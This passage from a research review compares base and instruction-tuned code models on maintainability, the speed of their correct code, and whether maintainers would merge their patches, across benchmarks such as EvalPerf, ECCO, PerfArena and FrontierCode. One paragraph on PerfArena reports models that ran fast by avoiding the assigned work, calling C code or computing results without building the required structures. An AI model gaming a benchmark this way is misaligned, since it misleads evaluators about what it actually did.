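| Passed | 36% | 58% |
| Failed, with irrelevant text | 33% | 3% |
| Failed, with surplus code | 4% | 20% |
| Failed, with wrong or incomplete logic | 27% | 18% |

The base model often added surplus prose. Instruction tuning nearly stopped this but made surplus code more common. Wrong logic also became less frequent, but it fell by much less than the pass rate rose. Samples of 50 are too small for precise figures, though the changes in surplus prose and code are large.

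Chang and colleagues then measured surplus output automatically across all the answers. For Qwen models on completion tasks, tuning slightly lowered the share of tokens that looked like code, from 89.6% to 89.0% at 7B and from 94.0% to 90.7% at 14B. When DeepSeek models filled gaps, tuning raised the share of answers that contained a function or class definition from about 1% to between 13% and 17%. Natural language appeared in about 3% of the tuned 14B Qwen model's gap-filling answers, but in 25% of those that failed.

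These measures assess how tidy the output is and provide little evidence about maintainability. The natural-language check looks for words such as "this" and "note", so a useful comment can trigger it. A new helper function counts as an extra definition, although moving part of a long function into a helper often makes code easier to change. None of the measures covers naming, branching or how hard the passing programs would be to modify.

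Surplus output affects quality comparisons because static analysis tools score all the code they are given. If researchers leave a tuned model's unrequested functions in the file, the extra lines lower the file's Maintainability Index and may add warnings, but removing them makes the model's code look neater than what a programmer would see in an editor.

### Twelve stages of tuning

Official instruct models come with little information about their training data. Chang and colleagues therefore also tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B themselves, using the public data behind the instruct model Magicoder. They trained it first on 75,000 request-response pairs based on open-source code, then on 110,000 pairs with progressively harder requests. They tested 12 checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training).

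The model quickly learned to answer chat-style requests. After training on 5% of the first data set, about 3,750 pairs, it solved 75.6% of HumanEval+ from chat-style prompts, compared with 78.0% at the end of all training. Its score on a set of data-science requests rose later, from 14.6% to 33.2% near the start of the second data set. Over the whole process, ClassEval completion rose from 35.9% to 59.3%, while BigCodeBench completion fell from 39.7% to 27.9%.

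The tuning in this experiment lowered the base model's score by twelve points, while Alibaba's own, much more extensive tuning raised it by seven, to 46.5%, on the same tasks. The effect of instruction tuning evidently varies widely with the training recipe, so a result from one developer's model may not apply to another's.

Scores from single checkpoints are not very reliable, so averages over several checkpoints are a safer guide. During training on the second data set, the SAFIM score went from 50.5% to 37.4%, then to 48.2%, 50.9% and 45.3%.

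### BigCodeBench's two versions

The researchers ran the same checkpoints on both versions of BigCodeBench, so we can also compare prompt formats. The table gives average pass rates.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Complete | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | Not tested |
| Seven checkpoints from the first data set | 37.0% | 35.3% |
| Five checkpoints from the second data set | 31.3% | 34.3% |

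Early in tuning, the model did slightly better when given a program to continue than when given a request. Later it did better with a request, mostly because its completion score had fallen. The effect of prompt format therefore depends on how much tuning a model has had and what kind.

In the usual comparison, the base model is tested on Complete and the final checkpoint on Instruct, which mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the prompt format. The scores are 39.7% and 33.3%, an apparent loss of 6.4 points from tuning. With the completion prompt held fixed, the loss is 11.8 points. Switching the tuned model to Instruct recovers 5.4 of those points.

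Comparing BigCodeBench's Complete and Instruct prompts does not isolate the effect of format, because the two versions also contain different amounts of information. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a study of how models behave when they can see the tests, uses the harder BigCodeBench tasks. It describes Complete prompts as having detailed docstrings with parameter types, usage examples and notes, and Instruct prompts as condensing the task into a shorter request. A model that handles requests well could still do worse on Instruct because the prompt leaves out a detail.

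BigCodeBench presents the difference between its Complete and Instruct prompts as deliberate. Its leaderboard describes Complete as testing coding and Instruct as testing whether a model understands what a person wants. It also marks which models were tested in a chat setting, while the others continued the code directly. "Format" can therefore mean the task's wording, its level of detail or the template around it, and these can vary separately.

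A fair comparison of maintainability would put the same information in the completion and chat prompts and score only the code the model wrote, excluding any docstring the benchmark supplied.

### Prompt wording, readability and code smells

Several researchers have varied the prompt for a single model and measured something closer to maintainability. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* reports the most detailed experiment, which gave Anthropic's Claude 4.6, an instruct model, 16 prompts for each of 328 short Python tasks. One prompt contained only a description of the task, and another added seven elements, including a function signature (the function's name and parameters), examples, a style description and constraints. The other 14 either added one of the seven elements to the description or removed one from the full prompt.

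The researchers kept the 5,024 programs that passed their tests and scored them with a readability model. The model was trained on 360 snippets that people had labelled as readable or not, and it matched those labels about three quarters of the time.

Style descriptions and constraints clearly helped only bare prompts. Removing the signature from a full prompt clearly changed readability (p = 0.003), but adding it to a bare one did not (p = 0.24). All seven prompt elements together explained less than 30% of the variation in scores.

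The researchers rewrote HumanEval's docstrings as plain requests for this experiment, so every prompt was chat-style and there was no comparison with completion prompts. But a completion-style prompt always supplies a signature, and the signature result suggests one way that format could help.

Signatures do less well in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024), where prompts with signatures or worked examples led to more Pylint messages, especially warnings and errors, but at most small differences in complexity. The two results may be compatible. A signature can refer to a type that the generated code never imports, or include a parameter that the code never uses. Pylint would report either problem, even if the signature's names made the function easier to read.

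*A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a base model on chat-style prompts. The researchers gave the CodeLlama-7B base model Python functions containing known smells, either alone or after an instruction. One instruction said only to complete the code, another described the user as an expert who cared about clean code, and the most detailed listed smells to avoid. The researchers then scored how likely the model was to generate the smelly passages, from 0 to 1.

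With the most detailed instruction, that probability fell for seven of the ten smells they report and rose for three, including putting several statements on one line. For some smells, adding advice about quality made little difference. The simple instruction to complete the code lowered the score for a missing final line break by 0.50, and the detailed instruction lowered it by 0.52. For unused imports, the reductions were 0.12 and 0.11. The advice helped more with overly general exceptions, where the reduction grew from 0.05 to 0.15.

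Plain-language instructions can thus affect how a base model scores code, even without instruction tuning. The result is weaker evidence about the code the model would write, because Velasco and colleagues scored existing passages from GitHub in this comparison, and a model that assigns a lower probability to one smelly passage might still write another. In a follow-up, a prompt listing the smells lowered the median score for unused imports from 0.52 to 0.23. The comparison prompt again had no instruction, so much of that drop could also come from the presence of an instruction rather than its content.

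*Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Dong, 2025) tested three instruct models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 378 tasks with five kinds of prompt. Prompts with simple quality constraints reduced code smell density by 7% to 15%. In one case, such a prompt led a model to replace an outdated library call and drop an unused variable.

Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their own code made it worse. The rewrites became longer, and one used a constant that it never defined, apparently to make the code look more modular. Undefined variables were among the most common smells in Dong's results, partly because some tasks depend on code elsewhere in a project that the model did not have access to.

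Dong's modest improvement seems to conflict with Kadam's finding that quality instructions increased the number of issues. Both could be right if the instructions also made programs longer. For example, if smell density fell by 10% but programs became 20% longer, they would contain 8% more smells.

### Base and instruct models compared on maintainability

Few studies directly compare base and instruct models on readability or code smells. Early work such as *Evaluating Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models on Code Comprehension and Generation* (2023) tested how well ten instruct models performed coding tasks, not how maintainable their code was. RACE's comparison of specialised and general-purpose models can't isolate the effect of tuning, because those groups differ in many other ways. There is better evidence that tuned models' correct programs tend to be faster.

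The closest comparison for maintainability is the editing test by Singhal and colleagues, in which models fix problems that CodeQL flagged. Besides the pairs described earlier, the test includes three more in which tuning improved both maintainability edits and bug-fixing. The ranges run from each model's score with its worst prompt to its score with its best.

| Base model → tuned model | Maintainability, base | Maintainability, tuned | Bugs fixed, base → tuned |
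|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15.5B → WizardCoder | 4.5–6.1 | 6.8–13.0 | 40.9% → 51.6% |
| CodeGemma 7B → CodeGemma Instruct | 5.6–12.0 | 6.5–21.7 | 11.7% → 72.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B → Phind-CodeLlama | 7.8–15.8 | 15.7–38.8 | 55.9% → 77.3% |

For CodeGemma, tuning adds less than one point to the lowest maintainability score and almost ten to the highest. The best prompts usually contained expert hints, and Singhal and colleagues note that these often helped instruct models more than base models. Tuning may therefore improve how a model uses advice about quality more than it improves how the model edits code without advice. Mistral's base version, however, gains slightly more from the best prompt than its instruct version does.

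The CodeLlama result also suggests that the tuning recipe matters. Meta's instruct version reaches 23.4 on maintainability with its best prompt, compared with 38.8 for Phind's version. Meta's version also fixes fewer bugs than the base model, while Phind's fixes many more. A study that used only one of these models would therefore give a very different impression of instruction tuning depending on which one it used.

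In these tests, the model still edits code to address a problem that the prompt names, so the results don't show whether an instruct model writes more maintainable code from scratch than its base model does.

The best available clue to the default style of current instruct models is how their code compares with people's. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* compared code by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, with human code for 2,735 tasks. Average readability was similar, but the faults differed. When the human code was less readable, it mostly lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. When the best model's code was less readable, the most common faults were needless complexity and redundant comments, though some of it also had duplicate variables and pointless blank lines.

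This resembles the surplus code that became more common after tuning in Chang and colleagues' tests. Training on full, helpful answers could plausibly encourage models to write more code than needed. But the readability comparison included no base models, which might have the same faults, so the resemblance only suggests that tuning causes them.

Experiments with known training data show more clearly how tuning can change style. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) reports lower odds of code smells when a fine-tuned model answered harder questions, but difficulty and training both changed in that comparison. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) is better controlled. It trained three models on a standard collection of Python functions and their descriptions, and separate copies on the same collection with code smells removed. Each version then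 wrote code for 1,000 descriptions.

SonarQube found more code smells after training on the original data than before, and fewer after training on the cleaned data. One model's programs contained no commented-out code before training, five instances after training on the original data, and none after training on the cleaned data.

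## Efficiency of correct code across model sizes and tuning

Researchers have compared base and instruct models more directly on the speed of their code than on its maintainability. In experiments from 2024, larger models did not reliably write faster code, but instruction-tuned models often did. A careless comparison of running times can easily rank the model with slower code first, even though running time may seem more trustworthy than a count of code smells.

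### Why speed is hard to compare

Small inputs hide differences between programs, as in the shared-numbers task, but larger inputs do not always help. As *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* points out, a program that checks whether a number is prime can stop as soon as it finds a divisor. Half of all whole numbers are even, so the program often finishes almost immediately on a large random number. It runs for a long time only when the number is a large prime. Short runs are also noisier, because other activity on the computer affects them more.

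Average speedups can mislead too. Suppose model A's code takes twice as long as model B's on 99 tasks out of 100 but runs 100 times faster on the last one. A's speedup over B is 0.5 on each of the 99 tasks and 100 on the other, so its average is (99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100 = 1.495. A's code appears to be about 50% faster, although it is slower on nearly every task. B's average speedup over A is 1.98, so each model appears faster than the other. A geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 speedups together and takes the hundredth root, avoids this contradiction and gives A 0.53 times B's speed.

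Models also solve different tasks. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 models on 1,000 LeetCode problems and compared the running time of each correct program with that of a highly rated human solution. StarCoder2-15B's correct programs were the fastest, taking 2.59 times as long as the human solutions, compared with 3.12 times for GPT-4, but StarCoder2-15B solved only 0.7% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 50.8%. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, where it is harder to write very slow code.

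The same effect made GPT-3.5 seem to get slower as it improved. Between two versions, its pass rate rose from 42.3% to 49.3%, while its running time rose from 3.18 to 3.40 times that of the human solutions. On 210 problems that all seven commercial models solved, the two versions took 3.10 and 3.07 times as long as the human solutions. The apparent slowdown therefore came from harder problems that the newer version could solve and the older one could not.

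Comparisons of prompts have this problem too. In *PromptResponse* (2026), prompts tuned by a language model produced the fastest programs on average but also the lowest pass rate. Median running times did not differ significantly between prompts. The average may be lower only because programs from the tuned prompts failed more of the slowest HumanEval tasks.

### How EvalPerf scores a program

EvalPerf, the benchmark from *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, addresses all three problems. The researchers built it in four steps:

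1. They started with 563 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and had 21 open models write 50 programs for each. For 342 tasks, this produced at least ten correct programs.
2. For each task, a model wrote a small generator that could produce test inputs of any scale. The researchers kept doubling the scale until a correct program reached a limit of 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory.
3. They counted the processor instructions that each correct program executed, sorted the programs from slowest to fastest, and started a new group wherever the count dropped by more than about 20%. They kept the 121 tasks that needed enough computation and had at least four groups. The most demanding inputs in the existing tests would have left only 25.
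4. They kept the slowest program in each group as a reference, along with the percentage of programs in that group and all slower ones.

A new program's score is the percentage attached to the fastest reference it beats. For example, if the groups contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the programs, from slowest to fastest, their references have scores of 40, 70, 90 and 100. A program that beats the second reference but not the third scores 70, meaning it is at least as efficient as roughly 70% of the models' correct programs.

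Because the score depends on rank, one very large speedup can't dominate the average, but the score also doesn't show how much faster a program is. Counting instructions makes the results very stable, and the scores of three models each stayed within one point across four computers. But instruction counts can miss improvements in running time. When Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving generated code, about half of the efficiency results showed a shorter running time with no improvement in the instruction count.

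### Size, tuning and requests for speed on EvalPerf

Each comparison of two models used only tasks that both had solved and averaged the efficiency scores of up to ten correct programs per task. Across 12 pairs of different-sized models from the same family, the larger model did better in seven and more than 1% worse in four. DeepSeek-Coder's 6.7B instruct model scored 14% higher than the 1.3B version. StarCoder2's 7B base model scored 6% lower than the 3B one, while the 15B model scored 8.7% higher than the 7B. Doing better in seven of 12 pairs is not much better than chance, although the larger models' worst decline was smaller than either of these gains.

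Instruction tuning improved efficiency more consistently. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score rose by 19%, and StarCoder2-15B was the one exception.

The next table covers every task each model solved, so the task sets differ somewhat between models. "Best" uses the highest-scoring of up to ten correct programs for each task. The last column gives results for instruct models prompted to solve the task efficiently with a fast implementation.

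| Model | Base, average | Base, best | Instruct, average | Instruct, best | Asked for speed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 79.3 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 75.6 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 73.0 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 75.9 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 74.7 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 73.3 | 80.9 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 86.3 |
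| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 79.2 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 88.5 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

The average rises with tuning in all seven pairs, but the "best" columns suggest that the reason differs between families. DeepSeek-Coder's tuned models write faster programs than the best from their base models. CodeLlama's best programs are about as fast before tuning as after, and at 7B they are faster before tuning. Tuning seems to have made CodeLlama more consistent without teaching it faster solutions. A programmer with a CodeLlama base model could get much of the same benefit by generating several programs and keeping the fastest correct one.

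Some of the gain may also come from the prompt, because the instruct models received the tasks in their own chat format.

Asking for speed changed the instruct models' averages only slightly, by between −3.6 and +2.0 points, and often made their code less correct. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-33B's pass rate on the 121 tasks fell from 92.2% to 85.3%.

### Running times on tasks that every model solved

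Niu and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. They tested 11 models and compared running times only on tasks that all 11 had solved within ten attempts, 70 from HumanEval and 242 from MBPP. They ran each correct program on a simulated processor to reduce noise and recorded its time on the slowest test case. They then divided that time by the total for all 11 models. The figures below give the result as a percentage, so an average model would score 9.09, and a lower score means faster code.

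| Model | HumanEval runtime | MBPP runtime | HumanEval pass@10 | MBPP pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.95 | 9.58 | 68.9 | 81.0 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 9.87 | 9.61 | 79.3 | 83.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 9.93 | 9.54 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| WizardCoder 7B | 9.35 | 8.54 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| WizardCoder 13B | 9.18 | 8.83 | 75.0 | 81.5 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 9.04 | 8.60 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B base | 9.40 | 9.42 | 79.9 | 82.0 |
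| DeepSeek-Coder 33B instruct | 7.54 | 8.93 | 93.9 | 90.0 |

As CodeLlama grows, it solves more tasks, but the running time of its correct code barely changes. Larger WizardCoder models write code that runs in 3% less time on HumanEval, with no change on MBPP. Instruction tuning has a larger effect, cutting the running time of DeepSeek-Coder's code by 20% on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP. Code from WizardCoder, an instruction-tuned family, also runs 6% to 11% faster than CodeLlama's at each size.

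The HumanEval result for DeepSeek-Coder covers only 70 shared tasks, so extremely slow programs from the base model on two of them could account for the whole difference. The smaller gain on MBPP, which has more than three times as many shared tasks, is probably more reliable.

HumanEval and MBPP also have small test inputs, which may hide an advantage for stronger models. On both sets, GPT-3.5's code ran slightly faster than GPT-4's. On 24 easy LeetCode problems, which had far more tests, GPT-4's code was the fastest of the three models compared. In one HumanEval task involving prime numbers, GPT-3.5's code looked for divisors only up to the square root of a number, while CodeLlama 34B's tried every smaller number. For a number near a million, the first method takes about a thousand divisions and the second about a million, but the difference in running time would hardly show on small inputs.

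Niu and colleagues got somewhat better results from asking for speed. When they had GPT-4 write a program, suggest a way to speed it up and then apply the suggestion, its LeetCode solutions ran 1.18 times as fast on average. DeepSeek-Coder never gained more than 5%. However, they counted every failed or slower rewrite as a speedup of 1, so their averages could not show any harm.

RACE's time and memory scores are weak evidence about default speed, because each prompt states the complexity that the program should achieve.

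### Speeding up an existing program

Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang (2024), in *ECCO*, gave models a correct but slow solution to a contest problem and asked for a faster one. In the table, a speedup of 2 means the new program took half as long as the old one, and a memory reduction of 2 means it used half as much memory.

| Model | Correct, base → instruct | Speedup, base → instruct | Memory reduction, base → instruct |
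|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 46.4% → 22.5% | 1.02 → 1.63 | 1.00 → 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 45.4% → 35.2% | 1.04 → 2.26 | 1.00 → 1.20 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 48.2% → 43.9% | 1.01 → 1.07 | 1.00 → 1.06 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 41.5% → 49.8% | 1.03 → 1.70 | 1.00 → 1.07 |

All four instruct versions sped programs up more than their base versions did, but three of them also broke more programs. Waghjale and colleagues suggest that instruct models follow the request for efficiency more closely, while base models mainly preserve correctness. The base models' speedups are close to 1, about what returning the programs unchanged would give, so these models may have done little optimisation.

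The loss of correctness is less certain than the table suggests, because the instruct models' figures come from prompts with worked examples. With an instruction and no examples, CodeLlama's instruct version got 57.5% of the programs right, more than its base version, and still achieved a speedup of 1.44. For CodeLlama at least, the worked examples reduced correctness more than the tuning did. DeepSeek-Coder's instruct version did slightly worse without examples, getting 29.8% right.

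StarCoder2-15B was the exception on EvalPerf, where tuning did not make its code more efficient. On ECCO, however, tuning improved both the speed and the correctness of its code. EvalPerf's main comparison measures how efficient a model's code is by default, while ECCO measures how well the model responds to a request for speed. Tuning can evidently improve a model's response to such a request without making its default code more efficient.

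ECCO reports average speedups, which *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* criticises as too sensitive to a few tasks. Another ECCO experiment illustrates this sensitivity. When models criticised and rewrote their own code, the average speedup rose, from 1.64 to 2.72 for GPT-4o, while the share of correct programs fell from 66.6% to 47.8%. ECCO reports that written criticism produced large gains in a few cases and broke other programs. Giving models the results of running their code produced smaller gains in more cases and preserved correctness better.

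CodeLlama's 70B model achieved better speedups than the smaller versions when editing code. When models wrote programs from a description, larger ones solved more problems, but their solutions did not consistently run faster.

### The gap with human solutions

EffiBench seems to show that even the strongest models of 2024 wrote much less efficient code than humans. GPT-4's correct programs took 3.12 times as long as the human solutions on average and 13.9 times as long in the worst case. Their memory use, added up over the whole run, was 6.4 times as high. In one problem, GPT-3.5 stored a full two-dimensional table of intermediate results, while the human solution kept only the latest row and a list of running totals. GPT-3.5's program used 70 times as much memory by this measure.

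The typical threefold gap in running time is somewhat suspect. On the 210 shared problems, GPT-4's programs averaged 3.06 times the human running time and never exceeded 4.04 times, so at least half took more than twice as long. Differences between algorithms usually produce a much wider spread, from no gap to a factor of hundreds. All 42 models, weak and strong, also averaged between 2.6 and 3.4 times the human time. A fixed overhead in running the generated programs, such as loading extra libraries, could explain much of this pattern.

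Such an overhead would also shrink the differences between models, so EffiBench is a weak test of size and tuning. Neither made a clear difference for CodeLlama. Its 34B and 70B models solved similar shares of the problems, and their programs took 2.98 and 3.19 times as long as the human ones. The tuned 34B model's programs took 3.04 times as long.

### How far the 2024 results go

The 2024 evidence that tuning makes code faster is stronger than the evidence that size does. EvalPerf and Niu et al. both found faster default code after tuning, using different test inputs and efficiency measures. However, they tested some of the same models, including the base and instruct versions of DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Tuning plausibly helps because a stronger model often writes the tuning data, and the tuned model learns to code in the same way, such as by calling a built-in function instead of writing a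 loop. This would also explain why the gain depends on the tuning recipe.

Comparing models only on tasks they all solve is fair, but it limits the finding that size has little effect to tasks the weaker model can solve. On those tasks, a small model may already produce the standard fast solution, which leaves a larger one little room to do better. If size helps mainly on difficult programs, these experiments would miss most of the benefit.

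### Newer models and heavier programs

In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) compared 13 current models in seven programming languages. They used 99 LeetCode problems whose human solutions vary widely in speed, and ten programs that need a lot of computation, such as a simulation of the planets' motion. They ran each program seven times, compared two models only on problems both had solved in the same language, and averaged the differences with geometric means.

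The table shows how likely a model's code is to run faster than another model's on a problem both solve, so 50% is average. Price is only a rough guide to a model's size.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | LeetCode problems | Heavy programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 46% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.25 | 47% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | 62% | 72% |
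| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 54% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 39% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 58% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | 53% | 65% |

The differences are modest on the LeetCode problems, where the other 12 models' code took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's, and both of OpenAI's cheap models in the table took 1.23 times as long. On the heavy programs, Luna's code took 2.76 times as long as Astra's and GPT-5.4 mini's took 3.61 times as long, although the mini model solved only 24 of the 70 cases. The gap between Luna and Sol, which are from the same generation, is also much wider on the heavy programs. We would expect this if larger models have an advantage that is hard to see on easy tasks.

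But more expensive models do not reliably write faster code. Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, and its code is no faster overall. Opus 5.5 costs less than the older Opus 4.8 and writes much faster code.

Rua and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a model's pass rate and the speed of its code after correcting for multiple tests. The correlation was 0.59 on both sets of tasks and was significant before the correction. With 13 models, the result doesn't rule out a moderate link. On the heavy programs, models with higher pass rates wrote code that used significantly less energy.

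A program can also run fast because it avoids the assigned work. Claude Opus 5.5's Python version of the planetary simulation called code that the model had written in C, a much faster language, and ran 64 times faster than the next fastest program. For a program that was supposed to build tree structures, other models calculated the result without building any. Rua and colleagues excluded these solutions from the speed rankings, but a benchmark that checked only the output would have rewarded them.

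### Data-science code

In *DSEffi-Bench*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,000 tasks based on Stack Overflow questions about slow data-science code. For each task, the fastest correct program scores 100 and the slowest scores 0, with a logarithmic scale between them. On the median task, the slowest program takes 14.5 times as long as the fastest.

GPT-5.4 solved 66.9% of the tasks and its mini version solved 62.2%, but their correct programs scored almost the same, 71.7 and 71.6. Kimi-K2.5 solved only 40.2% but had the highest score, 73.6. It also came first among six models on the 131 tasks that all six solved, so its lead isn't due to having solved easier tasks. Devstral-2, which has 123 billion parameters, came last in that comparison.

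Qwen2.5-Coder's 14B and 32B models come closer to a controlled test of size because they solved similar shares of the tasks, 32.8% and 34.1%. The 14B model scored 46.4 and the 32B model scored 54.7. On a task with the median spread, this eight-point difference means the larger model's program is about 25% faster. The 32B model led on NumPy, Pandas, PyTorch, SciPy and Polars, the benchmark's five main libraries. However, this is only one pair of models from 2024, and they did not solve exactly the same tasks.

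Stronger models seem to make different efficiency mistakes, not just fewer. Gong and colleagues compared the slowest and fastest correct programs for 868 tasks and classified the reason for each gap. The reason was a Python loop in place of a single operation on a whole array or table in 29.6% of the slow programs written by open code-specialised models, compared with 7.3% of those written by leading commercial models. The commercial models' most common problem was using methods with more overhead than the task needed, which accounted for 29.3% of their slow programs and 9.3% of the code-specialised models'.

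The human reference solutions scored 86.6. Kimi scored 13 points lower, which on a task with the median spread means its code takes about 1.4 times as long to run, a much smaller gap than EffiBench reported. The gap may be wider in other languages. Kadam cites EffiBench-X, a multilingual successor to EffiBench, in which models fell further behind human experts in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

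The 2024 finding about size therefore holds only in part. A larger or stronger model still doesn't guarantee faster code, as GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 show, but the cheapest models fall well behind on demanding programs. The finding about tuning has no comparable update, because neither PerfArena nor DSEffi-Bench compares base and instruct versions of the same model.

### Feedback and whole repositories

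Newer models can speed up their code considerably when given more than a general request to do so. Gong and colleagues gave two models the running time of each line of their correct programs, then let them revise the code three times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose by 7.0 points and Kimi-K2.5's by 11.9. Adding a guide to common inefficiencies in each library increased the gains to 12.9 and 14.7 points, while the share of tasks solved fell by about one percentage point. The models chose among their revisions by running tests, which probably explains why they broke fewer programs than the models in ECCO.

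Using several models together can also make code more efficient. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, assigned writing, debugging and optimising to whichever models did each job best in a given language. Their system reduced the running time of 75% of the problems it solved, with an average speedup of 1.18. Models can also be trained to write faster code. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports a 7.75% gain in runtime efficiency for a 7B model.

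Speeding up a whole repository is harder, because a model must find the slow part and change it without breaking the code that depends on it. The benchmarks SWE-Perf, GSO and SWE-fficiency test this by having models write patches for existing codebases. Kadam's finding that stronger models do not write faster code comes from a comparison that included GSO and SWE-fficiency. This is less favourable to strong models than PerfArena's results on heavy programs, but both can be right, because a model may know the fastest algorithm for a familiar problem and still be poor at finding what slows down a codebase it has never seen.

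## From single functions to codebases that must be changed

Most of the programs compared so far were discarded after a tool scored them, so nobody had to fix or extend them. Tests on isolated functions also miss some common ways of damaging a codebase, such as writing a new helper when the project already has an equivalent one.

Stronger models might do better here, because a model that takes in more of a codebase is more likely to find an existing helper function and to see where the next feature will have to go. But training that rewards only passing tests may not encourage good design, because a poor design causes trouble in a later task.

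### Would a maintainer merge it?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, and its patch passes if the tests pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

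Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests, and METR's averages imply that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of those. They would have merged only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already accepted, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after comments. But METR also helped the models by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

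The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality. Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line, so extra size probably doesn't explain that improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as these two models, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker.

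METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence that quality is falling behind correctness. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when only the best model at each date is included, and it reverses for one of the three projects.

### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Having maintainers review every patch is slow. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance instead. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, each of which took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. The grading combines several kinds of check:

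| What has to be true of the patch | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| It solves the problem | Tests, which a language model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
| It breaks nothing else and meets the project's build and style rules | The project's own commands |
| The agent's new tests are meaningful | The new tests must fail on the original code |
| It changes only what it needs to | Limits on which files change and by how much |
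| It is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, which means they would not merge a patch that fails one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

A blocker need not concern correctness. One task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the error stream, and a multi-line warning should go through it as a whole:

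```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text today. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will split each warning between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero even though it behaves correctly and would pass a test of the program's output.

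Lu and colleagues report scores for the full set, the hardest 100 tasks and the hardest 50. Subtracting the smaller sets from the larger ones gives approximate scores for three separate groups. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest model they tested, and Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open model.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |

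The weaker model does nearly as well as the stronger one on the easiest tasks. Comparing models only on easy tasks could therefore miss much of a stronger model's advantage, as seems to happen with efficiency.

Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria.

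| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

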